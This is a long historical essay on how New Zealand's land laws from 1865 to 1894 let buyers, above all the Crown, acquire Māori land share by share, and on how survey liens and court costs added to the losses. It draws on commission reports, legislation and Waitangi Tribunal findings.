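Under pressure from Māori and some settlers, the government set up a commission on land sales in Hawke's Bay. Richmond chaired it. The other members were Frederick Maning, a judge of the Native Land Court, and two Māori commissioners, Wiremu Hikairo and Te Wheoro. They sat in Napier from 3 February to 12 April 1873. They could investigate and report to Parliament but could not cancel a sale. They received 301 complaints, and another 49 about old Crown purchases, which were outside their powers. They had time to report on 81, which they grouped into 34 cases.

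In his general report, *Hawke's Bay Native Lands Alienation Commission*, Richmond went through ten kinds of alleged fraud or unfairness and found nothing that ought in good conscience to undo a sale. He had some evidence for this. An accountant's check of parts of two dealers' books for overcharging and false entries mostly favoured the dealers. Torotoro said that Sutton, a Napier trader, had put off paying him until a steamer brought the money, and that he later realised the "steamer" was Sutton's store. But the commissioners saw a written agreement to postpone the payment.

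Richmond settled other complaints on principle. Wine and spirits made up 39 per cent of Waaka's account with one dealer, who also kept a hotel. Richmond and Maning decided that a man who had drunk part of the price shared the fault with the dealer and could not reopen the sale. Richmond also reasoned that a debtor could always end pressure from creditors by paying. Nor did he find the price of Heretaunga, about £1 6s. 8d. an acre, too low. A former chief surveyor thought the land would have fetched £3 or £4 an acre if the owners had been free to sell it in lots. Richmond replied that in 1867 they had leased it to Tanner's group for 21 years at a low rent, which had perhaps halved its selling value. He added that the lease may have been quite reasonable at the time, because the owners had intended to keep the land.

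His reasoning about the secret payments is harder to accept. He agreed that secretly paying a seller's agent would be a serious wrong, but held that Karaitiana and Henare were not agents for the other owners, because each owner seemed to have kept the right to refuse the terms offered to him. Yet in a December 1869 declaration, printed with the agreement in Papers Past's *Appendix No. 7*, the buyers' interpreter, F. E. Hamlin, said the two men had claimed the other owners' authority to make a binding sale. The chiefs therefore counted as representatives when the buyers wanted a contract for the whole block, but not when the commission asked whether anyone had bribed them.

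Richmond was also a hostile judge of Māori witnesses. He wrote that on questions of this kind the Māori belonged to "an age prior to morality", and he suspected that many complainants hoped to profit by getting out of their sales. Some had certainly exaggerated, and he caught Henare contradicting Karaitiana about the money. He did not ask the Māori commissioners to endorse his conclusions, since he thought they could not be expected to see these matters from a European standpoint, and they reported separately. According to an 1891 review on Papers Past, Hikairo's report tended to favour public dealings and the consent of all the people to any sale or lease.

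Richmond was much more critical of the Native Land Court. He called a certificate that named ten people out of many "necessarily false", because it declared them the owners by custom when they were not the only owners. He thought it worse that nobody had checked, before the Crown grant was issued, that the others agreed to give up their rights. In several cases the evidence clearly showed that they had not intended to. He wrote that the Court's procedure had "snapped the faggot-band", the cord around a bundle of sticks, and left the sticks to be broken one at a time.

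Read in context on Papers Past, that remark is a concession. Richmond was arguing that people who had accepted Crown grants themselves should not complain about the system. He counted 558 Māori in the province with grants they were free to sell, out of a population of 3,773, or perhaps one adult in four. He thought the only real injustice was when buyers had acquired weaker owners' shares one at a time, and that nobody could object when chiefs chosen openly by the tribe had sold a block together. His example was Papakura, a block near Heretaunga, where Torotoro was also an owner by custom and had again received nothing from the sale. Richmond's answer, in a report on Papers Past, was that Torotoro had probably done well enough out of the district as a whole. That may be fair to a chief named on many other grants, but it does not help the roughly three adults in four who were named on none.

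### Section 17 of the 1867 Act

Parliament had already tried to protect the unnamed owners. The judges generally considered only the people who came forward, so the names on a title could depend on chance. At Moeangiangi, a reserve of 1,092 acres north of Napier, two men sold their shares to the government in 1866 and then applied for a certificate. A third man happened to be in Court, put in a claim and got his name on the title. People who lived beside the reserve told Richmond they had known nothing about the application. He had no time to hear the government's reply, but he thought their story quite possible.

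Section 17 of the Native Lands Act 1867 required the Court to find out the rights of everyone with an interest in a block, including those who had made no claim. The Court could still put up to ten names on the certificate. But if there were more than ten owners, it had to register all their names and state on the certificate that it came under section 17. A judgment quoted in an 1898 parliamentary paper, held by the National Library of New Zealand, describes these steps. Land with this kind of title could not be sold until the Court had subdivided it.

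The minutes in Kete Horowhenua's *20th March 1873* record an ordinary case, the Hokowhitu No. 5 block, where the Court put four names on the certificate and registered a longer list of owners that included those four. Wi Mahuri complained that the owners had not yet settled whether his name should be on the certificate, and another man told him it was on the list for registration. He was better off than he would have been under the 1865 Act, because nobody could sell the land without him, but he had no say in leasing it. An 1891 commission, in a passage on Papers Past, pointed out that the named owners could let the land and keep the rent. It called section 17 a "clumsy attempt" at reform and its wording almost impossible to understand.

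Fenton seldom used section 17. Parliament had left section 23 of the 1865 Act in force, so the Court could go on issuing certificates in the old form. The new form kept land in common ownership under a long register of names, whereas Fenton preferred to divide it among groups of ten. Its ban on selling also made it unattractive to applicants who already had a buyer. In the Onepū East case, Richmond found that the Court had certified ten owners even though it accepted that a woman outside the ten also had a right to some of the land. He complained in his report, held in the National Library of New Zealand collection, that the Court had not given her the protection of section 17 and that the ten therefore had "the power of defrauding her of this share". The reform came too late for Heretaunga, because the Crown had issued that grant six months before Parliament enacted section 17.

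### Did Parliament mean the ten to be trustees?

Richard Boast writes in Te Ara's *Te tango whenua* that Parliament may have intended the ten to be trustees, although in practice they became the legal owners. *Updated Summary of Evidence of Samuel David Carpenter* (2019), prepared for the Crown in a Waitangi Tribunal inquiry, goes much further, treating the 1865 title as a form of trust. Carpenter argues that trusts were so familiar to propertied Victorians that New Zealand's politicians assumed chiefs with Crown grants would act as trustees for their people, whether or not the Act said so. Nothing in the Act stopped a chief from declaring himself a trustee by deed. Parliament may have considered imposing the duty in 1867. Carpenter thinks it did not do so because English trust law would have entangled Māori in lawsuits, and because rangatira would have resisted the idea that members of their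 own tribe could sue them.

The Waitangi Tribunal has found that the 1865 Act gave the unnamed owners no trust they could enforce. This conflicts with Carpenter's position less than it appears to, because he mostly describes what people expected, while the Tribunal describes what the law provided. The evidence from Hawke's Bay supports him on expectations. Richmond found that several communities had named their grantees expressly as representatives or trustees, and the judge at Heretaunga apparently believed that the ten named owners would have to act together. This is good evidence about the judge and his court but weaker evidence about Parliament, which had also set out in 1865 to extinguish customary ownership.

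The Heretaunga case directly tested the voluntary trust. In 1869 Tanner, a lessee, heard that another buyer was after the share of Apera Pahoro, who was ready to sell to almost anyone. On Wilson's advice, Pahoro and another of the ten, Paramena Oneone, signed deeds declaring that they held their shares in trust for their hapū. Pahoro kept trying to sell. Wilson then advised that the deeds were a doubtful protection against outside buyers, and on 29 July Tanner took a conveyance of the share for himself and his partners. Two hapū members named in the trust deed signed to confirm the conveyance. The account on Papers Past shows that the deed had some effect, since Tanner thought those signatures worth getting. But the trust existed only because Tanner wanted to keep out a competitor, and it ended when he decided to buy the share himself.

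Waaka's lawsuit also suggests that the law did not treat him as a trustee. Wilson swore that the hapū and Karaitiana had joined in instructing him, yet Waaka could stop the case alone. If the law had already treated Waaka as a trustee, his hapū would have had a strong reason of its own to continue the case.

Carpenter's point about lawsuits has some force, because litigation was expensive and Māori in Hawke's Bay avoided the local lawyers. But not all tribal members were as deferential as he expects. Torotoro complained to the commission about the Māori grantees who had kept the money from the sale of Heretaunga, not about the sale itself. A voluntary trust was also hard to set up after the grant had issued. By 1870 an official was trying to move Hawke's Bay owners' shares into trusts and found it slow work, according to his report in the National Library of New Zealand collection. Under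 an Act of 1869, owners holding most of the block by value had to consent to each transfer. These owners were usually scattered, and where settlers had already bought the larger part, the settlers' interests conflicted with the trust.

Richmond thought that Parliament could write a workable trust into the law. He wanted the Court to certify land to a tribe, hapū or individuals without changing how they held it, and to allow no Crown title until all the owners had knowingly given up their rights. Until then, a tribe or hapū could, if unanimous, elect trustees with defined powers to lease and sell, who would hold the money for everyone. He believed that Māori would understand this arrangement perfectly well, and that a member's creditors could not touch the money before the community shared it out. His proposals, on Papers Past, would not have prevented a bad sale, because a buyer who had paid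 the trustees owed nothing more to anyone, but they would have prevented what happened to Waaka's and Tareha's shares. In 1873 Parliament instead abolished the ten-owner limit and put every owner's name on the title.

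## Undivided shares: how land could be bought one owner at a time

From the start of 1874, when the Native Land Act 1873 came into force, the Court drew up a memorial of ownership for each block, listing the name and hapū of everyone it found to be an owner, including children. If a majority of the owners asked, the judge also worked out the size of each person's share. Otherwise the memorial listed the owners without their shares and included a plan of the land.

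Donald McLean, now native minister, told Parliament that naming every owner would fix one of the great defects of the earlier Acts. Other clauses also addressed complaints about the old system. Where more than two people claimed a block, at least three of them had to sign the application, and before ordering a survey the judge had to find out whether the apparent owners wanted a hearing. Lawyers could no longer conduct cases. A creditor who won a judgment against an owner could no longer take his share, which had been one of the threats facing the Heretaunga grantees. In 1882 the Supreme Court applied this rule to protect the share of a bankrupt named Henare Potae. The Act also weakened the role of Māori assessors, who now sat only when the judge wanted them and whose agreement he did not need.

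The rules on selling looked strict. Every memorial carried a condition that the owners could not sell or otherwise dispose of the land, except by a lease of up to 21 years. The Act allowed a sale only if all the owners agreed, or after the Court had partitioned the block into separate pieces for different owners. The judge also had to satisfy himself that the sale was fair, that the owners understood it was permanent and that the buyer had paid in full. A buyer who had once needed ten signatures might now need several hundred, some from the trustees of children.

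### The list and the people on it

Owners could be left off the list if witnesses did not name them. In 1886 Judge Rogan, who had run the trial court at Kaipara, told a parliamentary committee why he had left people off a memorial. "Neither Noa nor Renata would give me the names," he said of two leading men. His assessor had advised him to follow Renata, a chief of great responsibility, because any mistake would then be Renata's. People left off had little recourse. In 1878 the Court of Appeal had held that Apera Pahoro's written declaration of trust over his Heretaunga share was valid and bound any buyer who knew of it. But in 1885, in a case about a memorial, the Supreme Court refused to treat the chief Renata Kawepo as a trustee for people whom the memorial did not name. It held that the memorial was conclusive, and the judge added that an unwritten arrangement would not have been enough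 in any case.

Listing every owner had a different weakness. On 25 September 1873, before the Bill passed, the former attorney-general Henry Sewell told the Legislative Council, the upper house, that the Bill would force individual title on Māori "to the subversion of tribal rights". He gave the example of a tribe in which two-thirds of the members supported the Queen and would sell, while one-third supported the Māori king and would not. The Court would let two-thirds of the tribe's land be sold and set aside the rest for the objectors, which he thought would lead to war. Another member, Dr Grace, replied that Parliament had already tried to respect tribal rights by trusting ten chiefs with the land, and that the chiefs had turned those rights against their own people when it suited them.

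Grace was right about some of the ten, as events at Heretaunga had shown. Karaitiana Takamoana, the Heretaunga leader, was by then a member of the House and spoke against the Bill there. Yet the main grievances he had taken to the government in 1870 were that grants named only some of the owners and that the law presumed their shares to be equal, and the Bill dealt with both. He may have been answering McLean's speech rather than the Bill's clauses. Sewell's objection, however, proved the more accurate forecast.

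Under the ten-owner rule, ten people could keep the land for everybody by refusing together to sell. The memorial gave no one that power, and even a rangatira was listed beside everyone else, so his opposition counted as one owner's. The law also provided no way for a hapū to act as a body, as the Waitangi Tribunal points out, so the community could not make a decision about its land that a court would enforce. If a meeting resolved to keep the block, any member could still sign a buyer's deed, which let buyers try to persuade the owners one at a time.

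### What an owner could do with a share

Owners under a memorial held undivided shares, as the ten Heretaunga grantees had. If a hundred people held a block equally, each owned a hundredth of every acre and none had an acre of their own. The Tribunal panel that inquired into the Tūranga district, around Gisborne, called this "a kind of virtual individual title". It was individual because a named person held the share and could part with it, but only virtual because that person could not point to the land it represented.

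An owner therefore could not fence off his share, since any fence would enclose ground that belonged equally to his relatives. If he cleared and planted a farm, he could keep the improvements for himself only through a partition. He also could not easily borrow, because the Act barred lenders from foreclosing on Māori owners and stopped court judgments from reaching a share held under a memorial. These clauses protected owners from storekeepers, but they also made the shares nearly worthless as security. In 1881 the Supreme Court held that owners under a memorial could not sue a timber company for trespass on that title alone, because they were not in possession of the land.

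Owners of undivided interests could lease a block if they all agreed, and families could go on living and gardening on it by the old understandings. The Tribunal's conclusion that individual owners, with no real means of raising money for development, "could do virtually nothing with their undivided interests except sell them" is therefore slightly too strong, but it is close to the truth for an owner who needed money and could not get every relative to sign a lease.

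### An example with invented figures

The figures in this example are invented, but they show how a group can lose land it would rather keep, even if nobody cheats and every seller is happy with his price.

Suppose a hundred people own equal undivided shares in a block of 10,000 acres, each equivalent to 100 acres. A buyer offers 6 shillings an acre (there were 20 shillings in a pound). An owner acting alone can neither farm his share nor borrow on it, and it is worth 3 shillings an acre to him. But every acre sold costs the hapū as a whole 10 shillings, including the 3 that the seller gives up. The other 7 fall on his relatives, who lose food-gathering ground, a route to the river, or the chance to lease the block in one piece.

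An owner who sells gets £30 for a share that was worth £15 to him, while the other ninety-nine owners together lose £35, about 7 shillings each. The table compares his position with what it would be if nobody in the hapū sold, assuming he stays in the community and bears his part of its losses from the others' sales.

| | The other 99 keep their shares | The other 99 sell |
|---|---|---|
| He keeps his share | no change | loses £35 |
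| He sells his share | gains £15 | loses £20 |

Each owner is £15 better off if he sells, whatever the others do. But if they all sell, the hapū receives £3,000 for land that was worth £5,000 to it, a loss of 4 shillings an acre. Each owner is then £20 poorer than if they had all kept their shares.

In principle his relatives could pay him to keep his share, at a little over 3 shillings each. But they would have to find the money again for each owner who asked, and an owner they had paid could still sell the following year. A rule that nobody could sell without the group's consent would have prevented such sales without any payment. Custom had provided roughly this, and the 1873 Act had no substitute that would still apply after a partition.

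The result depends on the land being worth 10 shillings an acre to the hapū. If it were worth only 5, a sale at 6 would leave the members better off overall, and a rule that blocked the sale would harm them. The true value must have varied enormously, and was surely higher for gardens and eel weirs than for distant bush that nobody visited. The example shows that an owner's signature on a deed is poor evidence that the community, or even the owner, was better off without the land, but it does not prove that any particular sale was a mistake.

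### Advances, scattered shares and partition

The 1873 Act seemed to rule out buying shares one at a time. It voided any deal in land held under a memorial unless the deal followed the Act's procedures, which required the consent of all the owners. Buyers got around this in three steps.

Buyers' agents began by paying owners advances on the price of a proposed sale. The Act required that owners receive the whole price "without any deduction", but it made an exception for advances paid to bind the agreement. A private buyer ran some risk, because he could not enforce a promise to sell. But an owner who had already spent the money had a reason to support the sale when it came to Court.

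The buyer then collected shares wherever he could get them, without needing the leaders' approval or a meeting. He could start with owners who were in debt, lived in another district or had quarrelled with their relatives, and leave those most determined not to sell until last. Each signature made the remaining owners a little less confident that the block would stay whole.

Finally, the buyer sought a partition. Under section 65 of the Act, if some owners wanted to sell and others did not, and a majority wanted the land divided, the Court could split the block into one piece for those who wished to sell and another for those who objected. All the owners of the first piece were willing to sell, which satisfied the condition that every owner consent. According to the Waitangi Tribunal, both Crown and private buyers routinely bought up individual interests and forced a partition once they had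 enough.

The objectors received a new memorial for a smaller block, with the same ban on selling and the same exception, and a buyer could start the process again with them. If they wanted to divide their land further so that each family had its own piece, the Act required them to pay the full cost.

Parliament then made each of these steps easier. From 1877 the Crown could ask the Court to award it whatever interests it had bought in a block, whether or not the other owners agreed. An amendment in 1878 let private buyers do the same. From 1882 any owner could have his interest partitioned out, and the Tribunal considers that this made the ban on selling meaningless. In 1873 land could be sold only if every owner agreed, but by 1882 one owner willing to sell was enough to break up a block.

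In defence of these amendments, the 1878 provision was open to Māori owners as well as to buyers, and a family could have used it to swap scattered interests for a single farm. The law also did not stop a close-knit group from agreeing to keep its land. Hiraka Te Rango told a commission in 1891 that the 134 owners of the Owhaoko block had used a deed of trust to put their land under a committee, which managed it satisfactorily, but that the deed had been very expensive. Owners who wanted to keep their land had to find money and get everyone to sign, while a buyer needed only one willing owner.

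Partition could harm even the land that nobody sold. NZ Herald's *Waitangi Tribunal findings* reports that many Māori blocks in the Taihape district, in the centre of the North Island, have no legal access to a road. Before 1912 the Crown did not require the Court to preserve access when it divided land. Once someone sold or leased the piece beside the road, the Māori blocks behind it usually became landlocked. The owners could ask the Court for access, but the judge was free to refuse, and if he agreed they had to pay the considerable cost of creating it. The seller of the roadside piece bore none of this loss or expense, which corresponds to the 7 shillings in the example.

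### The Crown as buyer

The Crown gave up its monopoly on buying Māori land in 1862 but returned to the market in the 1870s, and the Waitangi Tribunal considers it by far the greatest beneficiary of individual title. The government could change the rules under which it bought, and it often used legislation to shut out private buyers and then set its own prices. It also undercut tribal leaders who were trying to lease land instead of selling it. Several Tribunal inquiries have found that its agents acquired individual interests unfairly, for "paltry consideration", and beyond the control of hapū leaders.

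The lack of a rival mattered so much because it let the buyer in this example offer less than 6 shillings an acre. He only had to offer more than the 3 shillings that the share was worth to an owner on his own. At 4 shillings the owner still gained by selling, but the hapū's loss rose from 4 shillings an acre to 6. Under the old pre-emption, sellers acting together through their leaders could at least hold out for more. An owner selling one share in a hundred had no such bargaining power, because his refusal barely inconvenienced the buyer.

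In 1894 Parliament restored Crown pre-emption over the whole country, except for certain named blocks. The Liberal government then bought land on a massive scale in parts of the North Island. Ministers wanted a steady supply of farms for settlers and believed that the colony's success depended on it. The historian Angela Ballara has suggested that they could have supplied these farms and still kept the Treaty's promises, though settlement might have been slower and more of it would have been on leased land. The Liberals themselves favoured leasehold in the 1890s, so leasing more land would not have required them to hold the opinions of a later century. In 1899, under pressure from Kotahitanga, a movement that ran its own Māori parliament, the government agreed to stop buying, but it started again in 1905.

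In southern Kaipara, where Rogan had held his first hearings, the Court determined title to almost 130,000 acres in the late nineteenth century. By 1900, almost 115,000 of those acres, or nearly nine-tenths, had passed out of Māori ownership, according to Scoop, a New Zealand news site that publishes official statements. That total includes sales under both the ten-owner rule and the 1873 Act, to both settlers and the Crown, so it does not show how much land was bought one share at a time.

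The Crown was a major buyer in the Taihape district. *Nineteenth century Crown purchasing* (2020), a set of closing submissions for Māori claimants there, states that the Crown still holds 53.95 per cent of the district as a result of its purchases. The submissions describe the Crown's methods as ruthless and forceful. They argue one side of the case, and the percentage does not show how fair the purchases were.

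A clear case of buying owner by owner comes from Te Urewera, the forested hill country inland from the Bay of Plenty, where the law was supposed to prevent it. In 1896 Parliament passed an Act, unique in New Zealand, that gave the peoples of Te Urewera powers of self-government and collective control of their land. Scoop's *Complete Te Urewera Report Published* summarises the Waitangi Tribunal's finding that the Crown undermined the Act's protections and bought thousands of small interests in the reserve's blocks from individuals. In the 1920s the Crown consolidated these interests into one vast block of its own.

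### What the 1891 commission heard

In 1891 the government appointed a royal commission to examine the native land laws. Its leading members were William Lee Rees, a lawyer, and James Carroll, a Māori member of Parliament. It took evidence from Māori owners, lawyers and officials, including the retired Chief Judge Fenton.

One of the lawyers, Cecil de Latour, told the commissioners that he did not know of any Māori demand for individual title. As far as he could judge, "it has been forced on them with a view to purchasing from them". He saw no reason why Māori should not be completely free to decide which lands to sell and which to reserve. He conceded that under English ideas each person might have a right to be "the arbiter of his own destiny", but he said that Māori custom inclined people to act with their tribe or family.

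The commission came to much the same view. It reported that all land in New Zealand had been held tribally. It said the Court should have issued titles to tribes and hapū by name, and Parliament should have provided a simple public way of dealing with the land, like the one corporate bodies had always used. The commissioners wrote that under the individual system, buyers had obtained land "from a helpless people", and "the strength which lies in union was taken from them".

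Rees had a personal interest in the matter. In the late 1870s he and the East Coast leader Wi Pere had begun to put Māori land into trusts, and later into a company, and both ventures had run into serious trouble, partly because of the land laws. Since 1884 he had argued that tribes should hold land on the model of a joint-stock company, so the report recommended something he already believed in. But other people without that interest reached a similar conclusion. Richmond, who had little sympathy for the Māori witnesses before him in 1873, blamed the Court's procedure for breaking up the group. In 1907 another royal commission, under the chief justice, Robert Stout, and the Māori politician Āpirana Ngata, condemned the Crown for using individual title to get around hapū leaders and buy as much land as possible, as cheaply as possible.

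The commissioners of 1891 overstated their case when they claimed that the frauds and sufferings of the previous decades would never have occurred if the Court had issued tribal titles. Crown agents had found compliant chiefs to buy from long before the Court existed. A tribal title would also have needed officers to act for the tribe, and a buyer could have bribed or misled them. But it would have stopped buyers from acquiring a block one person at a time from people who had no authority to speak for it.

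### Did the owners want to sell?

There was a case for individual rights, because some owners did want to sell. Many Māori had nothing of value except land, and they needed money for food, tools, clothes and debts. If sales had required the hapū's consent, a poor member, or one who had moved away, would have been left with property he could not use. The requirement would also have strengthened the leaders, who did not always deserve it. Individuals had interests in land under custom as well. Some supporters of individual rights were not trying to acquire the land. Sir William Martin, the former chief justice, for example, thought that each owner should be free to take his share out of the block.

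According to a memorandum to the native minister from March 1921, which Ward prints at the front of his survey, the government bought land from individuals because owners as a group had refused to sell. Its writer reported that Māori were "keenly averse to selling", that it had proved impossible to buy through meetings of owners, and that "therefore individual purchase had to be adopted". Had the owners been willing, buying through meetings could have saved officials years of work. The writer was describing how his own side had bought land, and had no obvious reason to exaggerate Māori reluctance. The memorandum is a late document, however, and officials in other districts and decades may have met less resistance.

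Someone who believes in individual rights can reply that people who wished to sell may have kept quiet at the meeting in front of their elders and spoken honestly only when the agent came to the door. The memorandum cannot rule this out, because owners would refuse in public and sell in private both in the invented example and if their leaders were bullying them.

The two explanations do differ about what owners would want from the law. Owners bullied by their leaders would want to be rid of collective control. Owners in the position of the example would want more of it, since each would give up the freedom to sell if the others did too. From the 1860s to the 1890s Māori repeatedly asked for legal powers for tribal committees, and Kotahitanga won its halt to Crown buying in 1899. This evidence is imperfect, because leaders organised these campaigns and had their own authority to defend, but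 it is hard to find a comparable Māori campaign for an easier way to sell single shares. In the Whanganui district, the Waitangi Tribunal's *He Whiritaunoka* found that rangatira were keen to make deals with settlers, "but only so long as they were in control of the situation". This suggests that the main dispute was over who made the decision to sell, rather than whether to sell at all.

Owners also had less choice than the word "wish" implies. An owner under a memorial could take a cash offer or keep a share that the law had made very hard to use. Some would also have sold a good farm with a clear boundary, but many might have kept it.

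Martin's scheme, put to the government in 1871, shows that Parliament could have provided for both the individual and the group. He wanted every owner named on the title, with a few acting as agents to collect and distribute the rents. Nobody could have sold or mortgaged an undivided share. An owner who wanted to leave would have had to go to Court and have his piece of ground marked off before looking for a buyer. The hapū would have learned in open court that he wanted to leave, and which ground it stood to lose, before anyone could lawfully buy that ground.

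## Survey costs, court fees and debt

Sir William Martin's scheme would have meant paying for a new survey whenever an owner wanted to leave the group. Under the Acts that Parliament passed instead, surveys and hearings cost Māori money from the first application onwards, and many owners had little except land to pay with.

Owners could lose land through three kinds of debt. The first came from obtaining a title, which meant paying for the survey, the Court's fees, lawyers and weeks of living away from home. The second was personal debt, such as store credit, mortgages and advances on a future sale, which owners agreed to, though sometimes only to get through a hearing. The third was rates, the local property taxes, which applied to titled land whether or not it earned anything.

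### The survey lien

The Court could not order a certificate without a survey, so claimants had to find a surveyor and a way to pay him. Under an 1867 notice in the New Zealand Gazette's *Native Lands Court Forms and Surveyor Instructions*, claimants were never to advance more than half the final cost, and were to hold back the rest until the Court had heard the case and passed the map, because the surveyor would have to redo the work if the map was defective. This advice suited claimants who had cash. Surveyors who worked on credit needed other security, so Parliament gave them a survey lien, a charge on the land for the unpaid cost of surveying it.

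At first a surveyor's only security was the Crown grant, which section 68 of *The Native Lands Act, 1865* allowed the Court to have delivered to him to keep until the owners paid. Section 77 allowed the government to advance money to Māori for surveys, which later made the Crown a creditor of people whose land it wanted to buy. Parliament tightened the rule on survey fees in 1867. Alfred Domett, by then registrar-general of land, explained in the New Zealand Gazette's *Land Appointments and Notices* (1868) that nobody could register a Crown grant while the chief judge reported survey fees unpaid. None of these rules let a surveyor sell the land. They mattered most to owners who wanted to sell or lease, because a careful buyer would insist on a registered grant. The buyer could pay the surveyor himself and deduct the money from the price.

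By 1886 a surveyor could obtain a mortgage over the land. A pamphlet in *The Pamphlet Collection of Sir Robert Stout* interpreted this mortgage as binding only the shares of the owners who had hired the surveyor, and proposed that Parliament extend it to all the owners' shares. The pamphlet also noted that Māori who paid for a survey and then lost the case could ask the Court to secure their costs on the land, which met the objection Wiremu Tamihana had raised twenty years earlier. But an owner who paid for the survey and won apparently had no such security against the relatives who shared the title.

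The Native Land Court Act 1894, reprinted in *New Zealand: Acts affecting Native Lands*, gave creditors a stronger position. Under section 65 the Court could mortgage the land for the cost of the survey or, if the minister approved, transfer a defined piece of it outright to the person owed. A mortgage holder had to lodge six months' notice at the minister's office in Wellington before selling, but the section did not itself require him to tell the owners. The minister could pay off the mortgage holder with money set aside for buying Māori land and take over the mortgage in the name of the Surveyor-General, the head of the government's survey staff. Under an amendment in the same collection, land that the Surveyor-General received for survey charges became Crown land.

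The 1894 Act included some safeguards. An official had to certify that the charge was reasonable, and a sale under the mortgage ended the survey debt even if the proceeds did not cover it. But a small lien could still endanger a large area. *Generic Claimant Closing Submissions Native Land Court, Chapter 2 Part 2* (Hockly and Loader, 2021), written for Māori claimants in the Taihape inquiry, describes how two Auckland lawyers, Campbell and Russell, acquired survey liens on ten subdivisions of the Ōruamatua-Kaimanawa block and in 1900 threatened to use their power of sale. The liens totalled £211 on 14,000 acres, or less than fourpence an acre. The government ignored the threat, and the lawyers do not seem to have carried it out.

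### Ōwhāoko

The Ōwhāoko block, in the north of the Taihape district, covered about 164,000 acres, which Māori had used mainly for seasonal food-gathering. *Crown Closing Submissions in Relation to Issue 3* (2021), by Crown Law, the government's legal office, traces the block's survey debt. The block was first surveyed in 1877, and by 1899 the liens stood at £1,683, about twopence-halfpenny an acre. Ihakara Te Raro and other owners petitioned for relief, and in August the government cut the debt to £1,080. A payment in September cleared the liens on the block's five subdivisions.

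Further subdivision created more survey charges. In 1906 the Surveyor-General received 3,916 acres of Ōwhāoko in payment. Surveyors had to mark off the pieces he received from the surrounding land, which created new liens. Owners mortgaged other pieces to pay for surveys, and some still owed the Surveyor-General money twenty or thirty years later.

The Crown argues that this history shows no bad faith, because it had reduced the debt substantially, it took only a small part of the block, and nobody had accused it of choosing the best land. The 3,916 acres were about 2.4 per cent of Ōwhāoko, which supports the claim that it took only a small part. But the percentage leaves out the £1,080, the mortgages and what the owners spent on hearings.

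Other owners paid proportionately far more. According to Te Ara's *Māori Land Court*, a survey often cost 20 per cent or more of a block's value. Ōwhāoko's size probably kept its cost per acre down, because surveyors marked boundaries, and a larger block generally has less boundary per acre. If the invented block of 10,000 acres with a hundred owners were square, its boundary would be about 16 miles long. Dividing it into a hundred square farms, one for each owner, would require about 87 miles of line. If surveyors charged by the mile, surveying the farms would cost more than five times as much as surveying the block as a whole.

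Crown Law accepts that excessive partitioning and the low value of much of the land made surveys a burden for some groups. In the early 1900s, officials asked the Court for survey charges as small as £2 18s. 6d. on one block and 10s. 10d. on another, according to the New Zealand Gazette's *Native Land Court Applications*. By 1930, owners nationwide owed about £115,000 in survey charges and interest, and a conference of government departments recommended writing off about £82,000 of it.

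### Fees and the cost of attending

The Court's fees depended on the number of days and witnesses a case took, not on the size of the block. The Court could postpone payment and take security, and under the 1894 Act it could have a caveat entered against the title, which blocked any dealing in the land until the owners paid. A party that failed to pay could also lose its appeal. Crown Law considers it fair that those who took more of the Court's time paid more. This fee system worked well enough for a small, undisputed block, but owners defending a large one could not control how many witnesses their opponents called.

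Living costs during a sitting were usually much higher than the fees, and people had to attend or risk losing their land to those who did. Hockly and Loader, drawing on research by the historian Bruce Stirling, show that the Court held all but two of its hearings for the Taihape district outside the district, mostly in Whanganui or Hastings. In 1877 people from Taupō needed four heavily laden coaches, as well as buggies and horses, to reach Hastings for a hearing on Ōwhāoko. Members of two Taihape iwi finished a 64-day hearing in Whanganui in October 1884 and began a 63-day hearing in Hastings in November.

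Taihape Māori repeatedly asked the Court to sit at Moawhango, a settlement inside the district. The Court's only official reason for refusing was that Moawhango had no telegraph, though the lack of good lodgings also seems to have been a factor. On 28 June 1890 Winiata Te Whaaro and Erueti Arani sent the chief judge a telegram about the Awarua block. They said that seven people had died during the three-month first hearing, held in Whanganui in winter, while families lived in tents without money for food, and that another had just died at Marton, where the Court was now dividing the block. "Our people are weeping for the corpses of their beloved," they wrote. The two men had a reason to stress the suffering because they wanted the hearing moved, but Crown Law accepts that sickness and deaths occurred at sittings and calls the telegram "sobering and deeply concerning evidence". The Court finally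 sat at Moawhango in 1894, for 81 days.

Estimates of the cost at Awarua vary widely. Newspapers reported that the Marton proceedings had cost the owners £25,000, though this seems to include the 1886 hearing. Agents who worked there put the cost at £10,000 or £5,000, and one settled on £7,000 as reasonable. Stirling points out that the agents had an interest in a low figure. He calculates that £7,000 came to only one shilling and fourpence per owner per day over eight months, when a labourer earned six to ten shillings a day. But this calculation implies that more than 400 owners attended throughout. If fewer did, each had more to live on, and £7,000 becomes easier to believe. Even that was a lot of money for people who had lost eight months' income.

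Stirling counts 1,535 hearing days for the whole district and estimates that attendance cost £107,500, or about £70 a day, excluding surveys. At this rate, the 251 days of hearings on Ōwhāoko would have cost about £17,500, ten times the survey debt of 1899. The comparison is rough because it applies a district average to one block, but it suggests that the survey lien was the smaller part of the cost of a title. Attendance costs created no lien, and owners paid them from savings, by borrowing or by selling land, so they do not appear in the 2.4 per cent.

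The Crown disputes some of the day counts. Stirling's 241 days for the Awarua partition include adjournments of up to a week and count part days as full ones, and owners asked for many of the adjournments. The judge should therefore not be blamed for every day, but families camped at Marton still needed food during adjournments. The Crown agrees that an average of 30 days across 53 proceedings was a significant burden.

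### The Crown's argument about costs

The Crown considers some of these costs unavoidable. It acknowledges that Taihape Māori had no choice but to take part and sometimes had to sell land to pay. But it holds that a secure title was worth having and that those who benefit should contribute. In its view, owners who sold or leased could recover the cost of a survey through the price or rent, and those who kept their land gained a definite boundary. The Crown had earlier argued that the cost of the Awarua hearings was significant but not unreasonable relative to the land's value.

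Comparing costs with land value works best for owners who sold, because they could pay from the proceeds. Owners who kept their land faced the same bill without any proceeds to pay it, so a cost that looked modest as a percentage of the land's value could still force them to sell part of it. Sellers could not always pass the cost on to the buyer. At Awarua the Crown had made itself the only permitted buyer, so no one else could offer a higher price.

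The Waitangi Tribunal's Tūranga panel supported the Crown on one point, finding that Māori clearly recognised the need for certain boundaries and precise ownership if they were to take part in the new pastoral economy. But the Hauraki panel, as Hockly and Loader quote it, found "many possible options for giving greater clarity and definition to land rights" without converting the whole system of tenure. The panel for Te Rohe Pōtae, the King Country, agreed that its district did not need conversion. These findings are compatible because a hapū could want a surveyed line around its land without wanting a list of people who could each sell a share. The outer line was also the cheaper part of the work.

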